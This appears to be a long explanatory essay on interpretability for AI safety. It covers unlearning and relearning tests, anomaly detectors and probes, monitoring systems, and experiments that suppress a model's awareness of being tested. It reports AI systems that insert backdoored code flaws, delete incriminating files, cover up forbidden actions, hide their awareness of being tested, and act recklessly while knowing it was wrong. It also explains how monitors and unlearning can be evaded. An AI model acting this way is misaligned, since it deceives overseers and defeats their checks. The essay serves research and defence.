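Deeb and Roger's test asks whether reminding a model of some forgotten facts brings back others. They chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. After unlearning all of them, they retrained the model on four fifths and tested it on the rest. The retraining never mentioned the test facts, so any that came back must have been in the weights all along. Their measure was

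recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after retraining.

They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, using historical dates, general exam questions and a filtered version of WMDP. When the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material, the recovery rate was at least 88%. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. With RMU on the historical dates, retraining still recovered most of the accuracy even after unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained material to 25%.

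Facts that the model had learned recently were harder to recover after two of the three unlearning methods. Deeb and Roger taught it random birth years for invented people, then tried to remove that information. The recovery rate for those two methods was below 35%. They suspect that late training makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, so a benchmark built on newly taught facts may overrate a method.

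Retraining a model on unrelated data can restore knowledge it had unlearned. Doshi and Stickland recovered almost all of the original performance this way. O'Brien and colleagues also found that circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, soon stopped working when they trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles.

A model can also pass the retraining test without having lost the knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not help recover the others. Some methods are designed to slow retraining, so a model may relearn slowly even though it still contains the knowledge. Deeb and Roger tried one of these methods and recovered the information after a more thorough search of training settings. Their test is also unsuited to general skills such as programming, because training on some problems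 teaches a model to solve others.

### Reading a set of results

Deeb and Roger also built a model in which they knew the facts were still present. They taught it random birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, which reduced accuracy to 35%. Retraining on other birth years brought it back to 83%. A model that had never learned any of the birth years scored at most 31.2% after retraining, a little above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

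Let *B* be accuracy before unlearning, *R* accuracy after retraining, and *N* the accuracy of the never-taught model after the same retraining. A reasonable estimate of how much knowledge came back is

recovered share = (*R − N*) ÷ (*B − N*) = (83 − 31.2) ÷ (98 − 31.2) = 78%.

Replacing *R* with the 35% gives 6%. Someone who stopped testing after unlearning would conclude that 94% of the knowledge was gone, when most of it was still recoverable. Even 78% may be too low. The unlearned model correctly gave only 82% of the birth years it was supposed to keep, so general damage could explain part of the shortfall.

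The never-taught model is easy to leave out, but the result is hard to interpret without it. Dividing its score by the original model's 98% already gives a recovery rate of 32%. If the original model also scored about 98% in the earlier birth-year experiment, a recovery rate just under 35% is close to what complete removal would produce. Facts from a model's original training usually have no never-taught model to compare with, so they must be ones that nobody could guess.

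The other rows in this table are invented, to show how the reading changes.

| Case | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After retraining | Never taught, after retraining | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger's model | 98% | 35% | 83% | 31% | Most of the knowledge was hidden |
| Invented case 1 | 98% | 35% | 33% | 31% | This test found no hidden knowledge |
| Invented case 2 | 98% | 35% | 58% | 31% | About 40% came back, and the rest is either gone or harder to reach |
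| Invented case 3 | 98% | 35% | 83% | 80% | Retraining taught the answers, so the test is uninformative |
| Invented case 4 | 98% | 4% | 33% | 31% | The unlearned model was avoiding the right answers |

Small differences in score mean little, because Deeb and Roger used test sets of 157 facts each and estimated a margin of error of up to about 5.5 percentage points for two runs. The model's score of 35% after unlearning was therefore hard to distinguish from ignorance, whereas a score of 83% was easy to distinguish.

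The model in invented case 4 scores 4%, whereas an ignorant model would guess correctly about a quarter of the time, so it must be using information about the right answers to avoid them. On a question with two options, anyone could recover the answer by choosing the one the model rejects. By Deeb and Roger's definition, unlearning has removed nothing from this model, even though it looks like the best result on a benchmark that rewards low accuracy.

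### Does it help to know the mechanism?

Hase and colleagues' discouraging results on localisation and editing have a counterpart in unlearning. According to Boglioni and colleagues, Hwiyeong Lee and others found in 2025 that targeting the parameters that localisation methods identified did not explain whether unlearning succeeded. Both results depend on the localisation method, though, and Guo, Syed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that some methods look for the wrong thing.

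Guo and colleagues studied facts about which sport an athlete plays. Earlier research suggested that models recall such facts in two stages. Certain layers first look up the athlete and add the sport to the activations for the name, and later components then extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Causal Tracing scores components by their effect on the output, which tends to favour the extraction stage. To find the lookup stage, the researchers trained probes to read the sport at each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply.

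They then taught three models the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes by changing the same number of parameters in either the lookup layers or the components chosen by Causal Tracing. When they retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half, they recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after the Causal Tracing edits and about 20% after the lookup edits. The lookup edits also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions.

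This is good evidence that knowing the mechanism can make removal more robust, but the relearning result comes from a single task. On another task, all the edited athletes played the same sport, so retraining on half of them revealed the answer for the rest. On a set of more general facts, retraining recovered nothing, whichever components the researchers had edited. If the 20% is a plain accuracy score, it is below the one in three expected from guessing among three sports, which suggests that the models still preferred the false answers they had been taught. That could mean the true answers were gone, or only that the false ones were stronger.

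Boglioni and colleagues could test the value of localisation more directly, since they knew where the information was. They restricted a simple version of gradient difference to the exact weights assigned to the forget set, and it scored 0.915 for precision. They then trained each unlearned model on other people's details, prompted it up to 200 times for each forgotten profile, and counted the profiles that leaked at least once. For email addresses, the restricted method leaked the fewest profiles in both models.

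The advantage disappeared for phone and driver's licence numbers, where the best of the ordinary methods resisted just as well, and in one setting a generally weak method leaked nothing. The models had learned the profiles in a late stage of training, which may have made the profiles easier to remove. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge in ordinary models may be less neatly confined.

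In Méloux and colleagues' terms, the method with the list had a complete "where" but no "what". Using it didn't require knowing how the weights encoded an email address or what algorithm retrieved it. Guo and colleagues needed to know slightly more, because they had to distinguish looking up a fact from extracting it, but they didn't need to work out how the lookup layers work. Two rival accounts of that process would have led them to the same edit.

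How a model stores knowledge can also affect how much other knowledge it loses during unlearning. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models while keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed. With all three methods, models that stored the unwanted knowledge more separately from the rest lost less of what they were supposed to retain.

### When a second route stays open

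Guo and colleagues' probes show that an edit can change a model's answer without removing the original fact. After edits based on Causal Tracing, the models gave the new, false sport in the format used for editing, but probes in the early layers could still read the original sport almost perfectly. The lookup stage still supplied the true answer, and the edits had changed only the mechanism that usually extracts it and puts it into words. A multiple-choice question could then draw on the same information through a different extraction mechanism, or retraining could repair the original one.

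Researchers don't have to list all the ways a model can extract a fact if they can find a point that all of them pass through. The lookup layers are a good place to edit because every later mechanism depends on what they supply. But a model may also store the fact in two places, and editing one store would leave the other working. An edit that missed an extraction mechanism or a second store could still look completely successful on the original prompts. To look for a second store, researchers could retrain the edited model until some of the facts return, then repeat the localisation to see whether the answer now comes from somewhere else.

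### Removing knowledge without finding it

The surest way to keep a model from retaining a second route to some knowledge is to keep it from learning that knowledge in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents about dual-use biology. In one version, a keyword list flagged suspicious documents and a small classifier decided which of them to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

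The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could resist. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, as one would expect if the models did not have it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is still a modest amount of retraining for a determined adversary, who might find it harder to obtain good data than to pay for the computation.

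Models trained on filtered data still did well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. So even if a model does lack some knowledge, it may still be able to help somebody who already has the right document. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts from a small part of the training data but not for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text.

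Filtering also depends on recognising the material to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) instead reserved certain neurons and attention heads for biology and let articles labelled as biology change only those. The researchers trained the network on part of the other text with the reserved parts switched off, so that it learned to do without them. After training, they set those parts to zero. In smaller models trained on English and Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish text still mostly updated the parts reserved for Spanish, which limits the harm from labelling mistakes.

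After the removal, a 254-million-parameter model needed 92 million tokens of retraining on biology to do as well as an ordinary model. Models trained on filtered data needed 85 million or 92 million, depending on how strict the filter was, while a model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million. By this measure, the first model had about as little biology knowledge as one that had never been taught it. The removal method required roughly 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

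For a model that already exists, distillation may be the better option. Lee and colleagues first applied ordinary unlearning, then trained a new, randomly initialized network to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Because the new network doesn't inherit the old weights, it has no obvious way to acquire knowledge that never affects the outputs. In several tests, it relearned the removed knowledge almost as slowly as a network trained on perfectly filtered data.

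The unlearning done before distillation still has to be good. In the arithmetic experiments, one method left the original model with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, which it was meant to forget, and only 62% on addition and subtraction, which it was meant to keep. Another method left the model with 1.3% and 80% on the same tasks. The network distilled from the first model was less resistant to relearning than the one distilled from the second.

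Lee and colleagues reduced the cost by damaging the unlearned model's weights instead of starting afresh:

*θ′ = (1 − α) θ + α β N*,

where *N* is random noise, *β* sets its size, and *α* sets how much of the old model to discard. They then trained the damaged model to recover its former outputs. A higher *α* made it more robust but took more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, it matched filtering for 60% to 80% of the computation, with labels for only 0.01% of the training data. The gains were less clear on an existing 2-billion-parameter model, which lost nearly 5% on a general knowledge test. Lee and colleagues attribute this to having repaired it with far too little data.

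### Coverage, but not a unique mechanism

Researchers can support the claim that a model no longer shows some knowledge without identifying a unique mechanism or covering every mechanism. If the model's weights are private, varied questions and attempted jailbreaks can be enough, provided that the testers are at least as inventive as the model's users. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach might be sufficient for safety, though they think developers tend to overestimate how hard they have made it.

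Showing that a model no longer has some knowledge requires evidence that covers every route by which the model could retrieve it. A mechanistic explanation can provide some of this coverage by identifying a place that every route passes through, as the lookup layers seem to be for athletes and their sports. The explanation doesn't have to be the only one that fits. The model's training history can also provide coverage, probably more reliably, because a developer who filtered the data or distilled a new network doesn't have to find each place where the old knowledge was stored. Both methods still need testing, since filtering can miss documents and distillation can copy traces of the knowledge.

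A developer should state the claim as a test result, such as that the model relearned the material no faster than a model never taught it, across specified kinds and amounts of retraining. Without such a model for comparison, the developer can use unguessable facts, as Deeb and Roger did, but only for knowledge that divides into separate facts. Nobody has an equally good test for a broad skill in a large model, so a developer who plans to publish the weights would have to rely mainly on how the model was trained.

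## Detecting anomalies in how a model reaches its output

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags any output that the model reached in an unusual way, even one that looks fine. It doesn't need a list of dangers, whereas unlearning helps only with knowledge that a developer thought to remove. Paul Christiano proposed the method in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows but doesn't report.

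In Christiano's example, an AI model predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show over the next hour, and the owner uses the predictions to choose a security plan. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because it represents a solid object that stays put and reflects light into the cameras. If a thief plans to tamper with the cameras, the model may predict the same picture for another reason. Anyone who sees only the prediction would conclude that the diamond is safe. Christiano therefore suggests finding an explanation for the model's predictions in cases without tampering, then checking whether it still accounts for each new prediction.

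Let *f(x)* be a number that describes the output, such as how strongly the model predicts a diamond on camera, and let *E[f]* be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input *x\**, the owner wants to know how much of the difference

*f(x\*) − E[f]*

comes from the reasons that normally make *f* vary. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs instead. A model may handle a strange input in the usual way, or an innocent-looking one in an unusual way.

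### Building a detector

In practice, most detectors replace the full explanation with a statistical summary of the model's internals. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose trusted data, meaning cases in which the developer is confident that the model reached its output normally.
2. Choose an internal description, such as the activations at certain layers, a set of features, or estimates of how much each component affects the output.
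3. Fit a model of the description's normal values, including how they vary together.
4. Set a threshold for the anomaly score, using trusted cases that played no part in step 3. If 1% of these score above the threshold, about 1% of future normal cases should too, provided that they resemble the trusted ones.
5. Measure misses and false alarms on cases where the right answer is known. Nobody has a good supply of naturally deceptive models, so researchers usually plant the anomalies themselves.

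A common score for step 3 is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case is from the trusted average, allowing for how the values usually vary. If *x* is the list of values for the new case, *μ* the trusted average and *Σ* the table of variances and covariances, then

*D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)*.

Suppose the vault model has a feature *d* for the diamond being in place and a feature *c* for the diamond appearing on camera. On trusted cases both average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation *ρ* is 0.8. Write *z₁* and *z₂* for the number of standard deviations by which *d* and *c* differ from their averages. The formula becomes

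*D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)*.

| New case | *d* | *c* | *D²* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | 13 | 13 | 2.5 |
| A thief tampers with the cameras | 7 | 13 | 22.5 |

If the normal values follow a bell curve, 1% of normal cases have a *D²* above 9.21. With the threshold there, only the second case sets off the alarm. Neither of its values is unusual on its own, since about 13% of normal values are at least 1.5 standard deviations from the average. The alarm comes from the mismatch between a strong camera feature and a weak diamond feature.

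### How many alarms are real

A detector's usefulness depends heavily on how rare the anomalies are. If *b* is the share of outputs that are anomalous, *h* the share of anomalies that the detector catches, and *f* the share of normal outputs that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = *bh* ÷ (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

This table assumes a detector that catches 90% of anomalies and flags 1% of normal outputs.

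| Anomalies per million outputs | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

Researchers usually report a different figure, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 2% of normal outputs score above half of the anomalies, and the anomaly scores higher in every other comparison. The AUROC is 1 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. But to catch all 1,000 anomalies in a million outputs, an operator also has to flag that 2% of normal outputs, which produces almost 20,000 false alarms.

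### What the description must preserve

Sharkey and colleagues argue that mechanistic anomaly detection mainly needs a good decomposition of the network into mechanisms, and perhaps no deep description of what each mechanism does. The vault example supports the second half of this. Replace *d* and *c* with their sum and difference,

*s = d + c* and *t = d − c*.

On trusted cases *s* has a variance of 14.4, *t* has a variance of 1.6, and the two are uncorrelated. In the tampered case *s* is 20, its average, and *t* is −6, so *D²* = 0 + 36/1.6 = 22.5, as before. Any reversible linear mixture of the values gives the same *D²*, because the covariances change in a way that cancels the mixing. An engineer who did not know what *s* and *t* meant would get the same alarms as one who understood *d* and *c*. This fits the minimum that Joshi and colleagues propose for classification, which allows any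 such mixing.

Leaving out information is much more dangerous. With *c* alone, the tampered case has a *D²* of 2.25, the same as the honest one. With *s* alone, it has a *D²* of 0 and looks typical. Someone summarising the two features in one number would probably keep *s*, because it accounts for 90% of the variance. This happens with real models too. When EleutherAI, a research group, measured distance only along the directions of greatest variation in a model's activations, the average AUROC fell from 0.871 to 0.796. In the earlier example of a model with two routes to the same output, a monitor that tracked one unit missed the rare prompt for the same reason.

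Keeping all the information isn't always enough either. Replacing *t* with *t*/(1 + |*t*|) is reversible, so it loses no information, but it squeezes large values together. The tampered case's *D²* then drops to about 3.2, too low to raise the alarm. A more flexible scoring rule might still detect the tampering, so the description and the scoring rule have to suit each other.

There may also be models for which no practical description works. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a predictor that in some sense doesn't distinguish between people really smiling and somebody tampering with the sensors. If no efficient method can tell the two mechanisms apart, describing the model in more detail won't help.

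### ARC's heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims to go beyond a statistical summary by explaining why a network's outputs follow a pattern, then testing whether the explanation applies to a new case. Nobody expects to prove such an explanation for a large network, so ARC works on heuristic explanations. These estimate the statistics of a computation step by step and can be revised when somebody finds a connection the estimate left out.

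For example, if *d* and *c* were uncorrelated, their sum would have a variance of 4 + 4 = 8. The actual variance is 14.4. The extra 6.4 comes from the correlation between the features, which exists because a diamond that is in place shows up on camera. This reason does not apply in the tampered case.

Real behaviour usually has several causes, and a developer may not know which are innocent. Suppose an explanation traces the trusted pictures of the diamond to three causes. In 90% of cases nobody tried to steal the diamond, in 9.5% a guard stopped the thief, and in 0.5% the cause is something nobody has examined. The developer is confident only that tampering accounts for at most 1% of cases. Any set of causes that covers at least 99% of cases could then be the complete set of innocent causes. Only the first two causes together, or all three, cover that much.

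Christiano's rule is to judge each new prediction by whichever qualifying set explains it least. If a guard stopped the thief, both sets explain the picture and the prediction passes. If the unexamined cause produced the picture, the first two causes explain none of it, so the operator gets an alarm. In symbols, with *pₖ* as the share due to cause *k*,

score(*x*) = minimum, over sets *S* with *Σₖ∈S pₖ ≥ 1 − ε*, of the share of the effect on *x* that *S* explains.

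Here *ε* is the 1% allowance for bad causes, and a low score means an alarm.

The rule needs an explanation that covers nearly all of the effect and separates its causes, but the explanation needn't be unique. Two explanations could differ on how the guard stops a thief and still lead to the same alarms. By contrast, an explanation that merged the first and third causes into "the picture did not change" would cover every trusted case and never raise this alarm. So the decomposition matters, as Sharkey and colleagues say, and competing explanations are harmless only if they separate normal from abnormal causes in the same way.

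The rule also flags innocent causes that are rare or new. If the trusted cases contain no attempted thefts, a new way of stopping a thief looks as suspicious as tampering. Christiano considers this a severe problem, because people want AI systems to find new solutions. A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help. The camera and the plate agree after a successful defence because the diamond is there, but after tampering they agree only because the thief altered both. Finding the common cause of the two readings could therefore distinguish the cases, but in 2022 ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it had settled what counts as an explanation.

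*Returning to ARC* describes a broader plan to explain a network's behaviour in training, predict from the explanation how the network will behave elsewhere, and use the predictions to train it better. Christiano thinks it very likely that computational regularities generally have good explanations, but more likely than not that finding one is much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%. Current detectors rely on descriptions much cruder than the explanations ARC is seeking.

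### EleutherAI's experiments

EleutherAI tested such detectors on what it calls quirky models. Researchers fine-tuned a model to answer questions as accurately as it could when the prompt mentioned Alice, and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when the prompt mentioned Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the output doesn't always show which process the model used. The detector learns only from the Alice cases and has to flag the Bob cases.

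In the first version, published in December 2023, a simple detector averaged an AUROC of 0.95, but a detector could reach that score just by recognizing the name in the prompt. EleutherAI then gave each character a range of names and kept the names used for Alice in the trusted data out of the test. With these changes, the best average for a detector trained only on trusted data was 0.87.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) extended the work to two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The trusted cases came from the easiest quarter of the questions and the test cases from the hardest quarter, since a detector in real use would also face unfamiliar material. For four of the tasks, the table gives the average AUROC across detectors and the AUROC of the best detector.

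| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Llama had learned Bob's rule for populations and sentiment, but the average detector did no better than guessing on those tasks. The "best" figures also overstate how well the method would work in practice, because an operator has no labelled anomalies to use in picking the best detector.

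Detectors did better when they also used the unlabelled test cases. The best average score rose from 0.85 to 0.94 for Mistral and from 0.76 to 0.79 for Llama. This approach suits a developer who can wait to collect some incidents and learn from them, but not one who has to catch the first incident.

Detection depends heavily on the choice of trusted cases, as an accident in one set of science questions shows. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy cases and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Detectors on Mistral averaged 0.52, probably because every test case looked abnormal, which would have hidden the difference between Alice and Bob.

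The experiments are also relevant to what makes a good decomposition. Sharkey and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders identify active features rather than active mechanisms. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors built on these features succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers as detectors built on raw activations, with a correlation of 0.99. They conclude that the two kinds of detector draw the same distinctions. But the correlation is between overall scores, so the detectors could still have missed different individual cases.

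Attribution gave a more independent signal. For each attention head, the researchers estimated how much the answer would shift if they replaced the head's activation with its average. In one task, Mistral judged whether one sentence follows from another. A detector that compared each case with its nearest trusted neighbours scored 0.51 on this task using activations and 0.96 using attributions. So the detector could barely find Bob's rule in the activations, but the rule did change which components mattered to the answer. On average across tasks, though, attribution had little or no advantage, and simply combining activations and attributions didn't help.

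Johnston and colleagues conclude that these detectors may be useful when little is at stake but need to improve before anyone relies on them when more is. EleutherAI also got mixed results with images altered to fool a classifier. Its activation detector scored about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier and no better than chance on one built to resist such images.

### Comparing a new case with trusted ones through the weights

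Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid having to describe the activations at all. They make many slightly altered copies of a model's weights and measure the error of each copy on the trusted cases and on the new case. For the new case, they count the original model's own output as the correct answer. If two cases rely on the same mechanism, their errors should rise and fall together as the weights change. The score is the average correlation,

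score(*x*) = mean over trusted cases *z* of corr[ *ℓ(z; w)*, *ℓ(x, ŷ; w)* ],

where *ℓ* is the error, *w* the altered weights and *ŷ* the model's original output for *x*. A low score suggests an anomaly. Here is an invented example with one trusted case and four altered copies.

| Case | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with the trusted case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
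| New, normal | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| New, anomalous | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoored models, which behave normally unless the input contains a trigger that an attacker chose. A backdoor has to leave ordinary performance intact, so it should depend mostly on changes to the weights that barely affect the trusted cases. On a benchmark of image classifiers with seven kinds of attack and four datasets, the method averaged 0.93 on a 0-to-1 scale that measures how well a method stops attacks without losing ordinary accuracy, and the next best method scored 0.83. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor.

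These results are much better than EleutherAI's, but they involve different anomalies, so they don't show that the method would have caught Bob. Christiano expects a deceptive model to use the same parts of the network for honest and dishonest answers. Its errors on the two might then be more correlated than a backdoor's. Preliminary evidence also suggests that the method detects images unlike the trusted ones. This helps spot unfamiliar inputs but could also cause more false alarms on harmless ones.

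Still, the method shows that a detector can work without anyone knowing which algorithm the model runs. It needs trusted examples, access to the weights, and anomalies that respond differently from normal cases when the weights change.

### Probes for known kinds of bad behaviour

When developers know what behaviour they are looking for, they can train a probe to detect it. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) uses a linear probe on one layer as the baseline for this kind of monitoring. Unlike an anomaly detector, a probe needs examples related to the bad behaviour, but it is less likely to flag inputs just because they are new.

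The examples used to build a probe can have little to do with the behavior it detects. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", models with planted backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers built a probe from two short texts in which an assistant answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether it was a helpful AI. The difference between the activations for the two answers gave a direction that separated the dangerous prompts from the safe ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. The probe read only the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

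Other directions worked almost as well. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. Identifying that random direction required the test answers, so it isn't a practical monitor, but its score shows how strongly these models represented the coming misbehaviour. At some layers, the main difference between activations on coding questions was whether the model was about to misbehave. A monitor for these models therefore doesn't need to use one particular direction.

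MacDiarmid and colleagues suspect that the signal's strength may come from the way they inserted the backdoors. If so, the probe could fail on a model that became deceptive on its own. Johnston and colleagues tried a related probe, trained on common misconceptions and correct statements, and it scored only 0.64 on Mistral's quirky tasks. Models or attackers under pressure can weaken detectors that read activations, so a monitor built without an understanding of what causes the behaviour may stop detecting it even though it continues.

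### Monitors in production

By early 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had described systems that use probes to screen requests for misuse and pass suspicious ones to a language model for review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered detection system for the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes are the lowest layer, followed by a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and human responders. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic.

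When anomalies are rare, most alarms can be false, and a second layer of review can remove many of the false ones. The earlier detector caught 900 of 1,000 anomalies in a million outputs and raised 9,990 false alarms. Suppose a reviewer confirms 95% of the real alarms and wrongly upholds 2% of the false ones. That leaves 855 real alarms and about 200 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real rises from 8% to 81%. But adding reviewers who see only flagged outputs does not help find the 100 anomalies that the detector missed.

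Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic wants monitors that read activations because people who read models' outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. By December 2026 Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey reports that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

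A monitor of limited reliability can still be worth running alongside others if it catches problems they miss, even if the operator doesn't know why it works. To depend on it alone, the operator would need evidence that it covers every internal process that could lead to serious harm, and none of these experiments provides that.

How much the operator needs to know about an anomaly also depends on what they can do after an alarm. Christiano suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case, but notes that this may be inadequate if a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can judge the flagged case correctly. The operator can block an output knowing only that something unusual produced it, but before retraining the model, somebody has to find out whether it had stopped a thief in a new way or had predicted that the cameras would show something false.

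## Investigating what a model believed and why it acted

After an alarm or an accident, somebody has to explain what the model did. People use the explanation to decide what to retrain, whether to release a model, or whether to call an act deception. Because the explanation is all the investigation produces, it has to be right to be useful, whereas a steering vector can work even if the theory behind it is wrong.

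Demand for these investigations is growing. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts. It now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar move at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Lindsey gives several reasons for Anthropic's shift, including that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigations of such cases often depend on what the model was "thinking".

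### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

Developers test models in invented scenarios that offer a chance to misbehave. If a model recognises the test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which Anthropic published with the model in 2025, describes 100 such test prompts. In one, the model could delete evidence that it had recommended companies that paid it. In over 80% of its responses, Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested, and it never took a misaligned action, one that goes against what its developers intend.

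To find out how much the suspicion mattered, the researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent it. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between the activations for paired statements, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real scenario. They subtracted each vector in turn at every token and tuned the strength by hand, aiming for the largest effect that didn't garble the text.

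All 14 interventions made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it take misaligned actions, at a rate of 8–9% for the most effective vector and 0–5% for most of the others. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones, which reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved on about 11% of the prompts without any steering.

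The controls are evidence against the simplest objection, that any hard enough push makes a model misbehave, but there were only ten of them. If a share *q* of all features had this effect, the chance that none of ten random features would show it is (1 − *q*)¹⁰, which is still 5% when *q* is 26%. The controls also matched the length of the features but not of the four vectors made from paired statements, which had various lengths. One of those four vectors produced the card's main example, in which the model finished its routine tasks and then deleted files that incriminated it.

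### What the rise from 0% to 8% can show

The result shows how Sonnet 4.5 acts when it suspects nothing only if the vector changes the suspicion and doesn't cause misbehaviour in some other way. If *M(v)* is the rate of misaligned actions with vector *v* suppressed and *M(0)* the normal rate, then

*M(v) − M(0)* = effect of reduced suspicion + effect of everything else that suppressing *v* changes.

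The experiment measures only the total effect of subtracting a vector. Anthropic acknowledges that a vector might combine test awareness with ethical behaviour, so that subtracting it weakens both. The company considers this less likely because the paired statements don't mention good or bad conduct, and the features don't seem to encode ethics. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the feature labels being complete.

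Suppression might also have damaged the model's thinking. Sonnet 4.5 deleted the incriminating files without reasoning aloud, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that it may have taken every available action without considering the ethics, or that its reasoning had deteriorated. In another run, with the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model wrote that using certain personal data would break company policy and then used it. Reduced suspicion and weakened scruples would each explain that case well, but poor reasoning would not.

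The 8% could also be too low, since a vector might remove only part of the suspicion. And it isn't an estimate of misbehaviour in ordinary use, where such temptations are rare.

The researchers collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model without steering it. Among those that didn't mention a test, four of the features predicted which responses were misaligned slightly better than chance. This suggests that the features play some part in normal behaviour, though they explain little of the variation. Suppression had smaller effects in other tests, leading to one or a few misaligned actions in 50 prompts about sabotaging research and none in a test about financial crime.

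Researchers could separate the explanations by suppressing the same vector in scenarios where the model is not already suspicious. Misbehaviour should rise there if suppression weakens scruples directly, but stay the same if it works only by reducing suspicion. Researchers could also make the scenarios more realistic without intervening on the activations.

Anthropic drew the modest conclusion that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. It also noted that even under the most effective suppression, Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than Sonnet 4. That comparison is useful to a developer choosing between the two models, whether the vectors reduced the model's suspicion that it was being tested or weakened its scruples. It would mislead only if much of the suspicion had survived the steering and was still limiting misbehaviour.

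### What later system cards report

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* (February 2026) describes a similar experiment. Suppressing test awareness made the model modestly more cooperative with misuse and harmful instructions, and had little effect on other evaluations. Opus 4.6 might therefore be more likely to help with misuse in real conditions than in tests. Alternatively, the model might recognise misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test. It would then do the same in real use, and the tests would be accurate. Zvi Mowshowitz comments in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this second hypothesis shouldn't be hard to test.

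By June 2026 the internal evidence was clearer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. The card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model didn't always say so when it was aware of being tested. It also reported that, according to Anthropic's interpretability analyses, on the occasions when Mythos 5 acted recklessly, it was aware at the time that its actions were transgressive.

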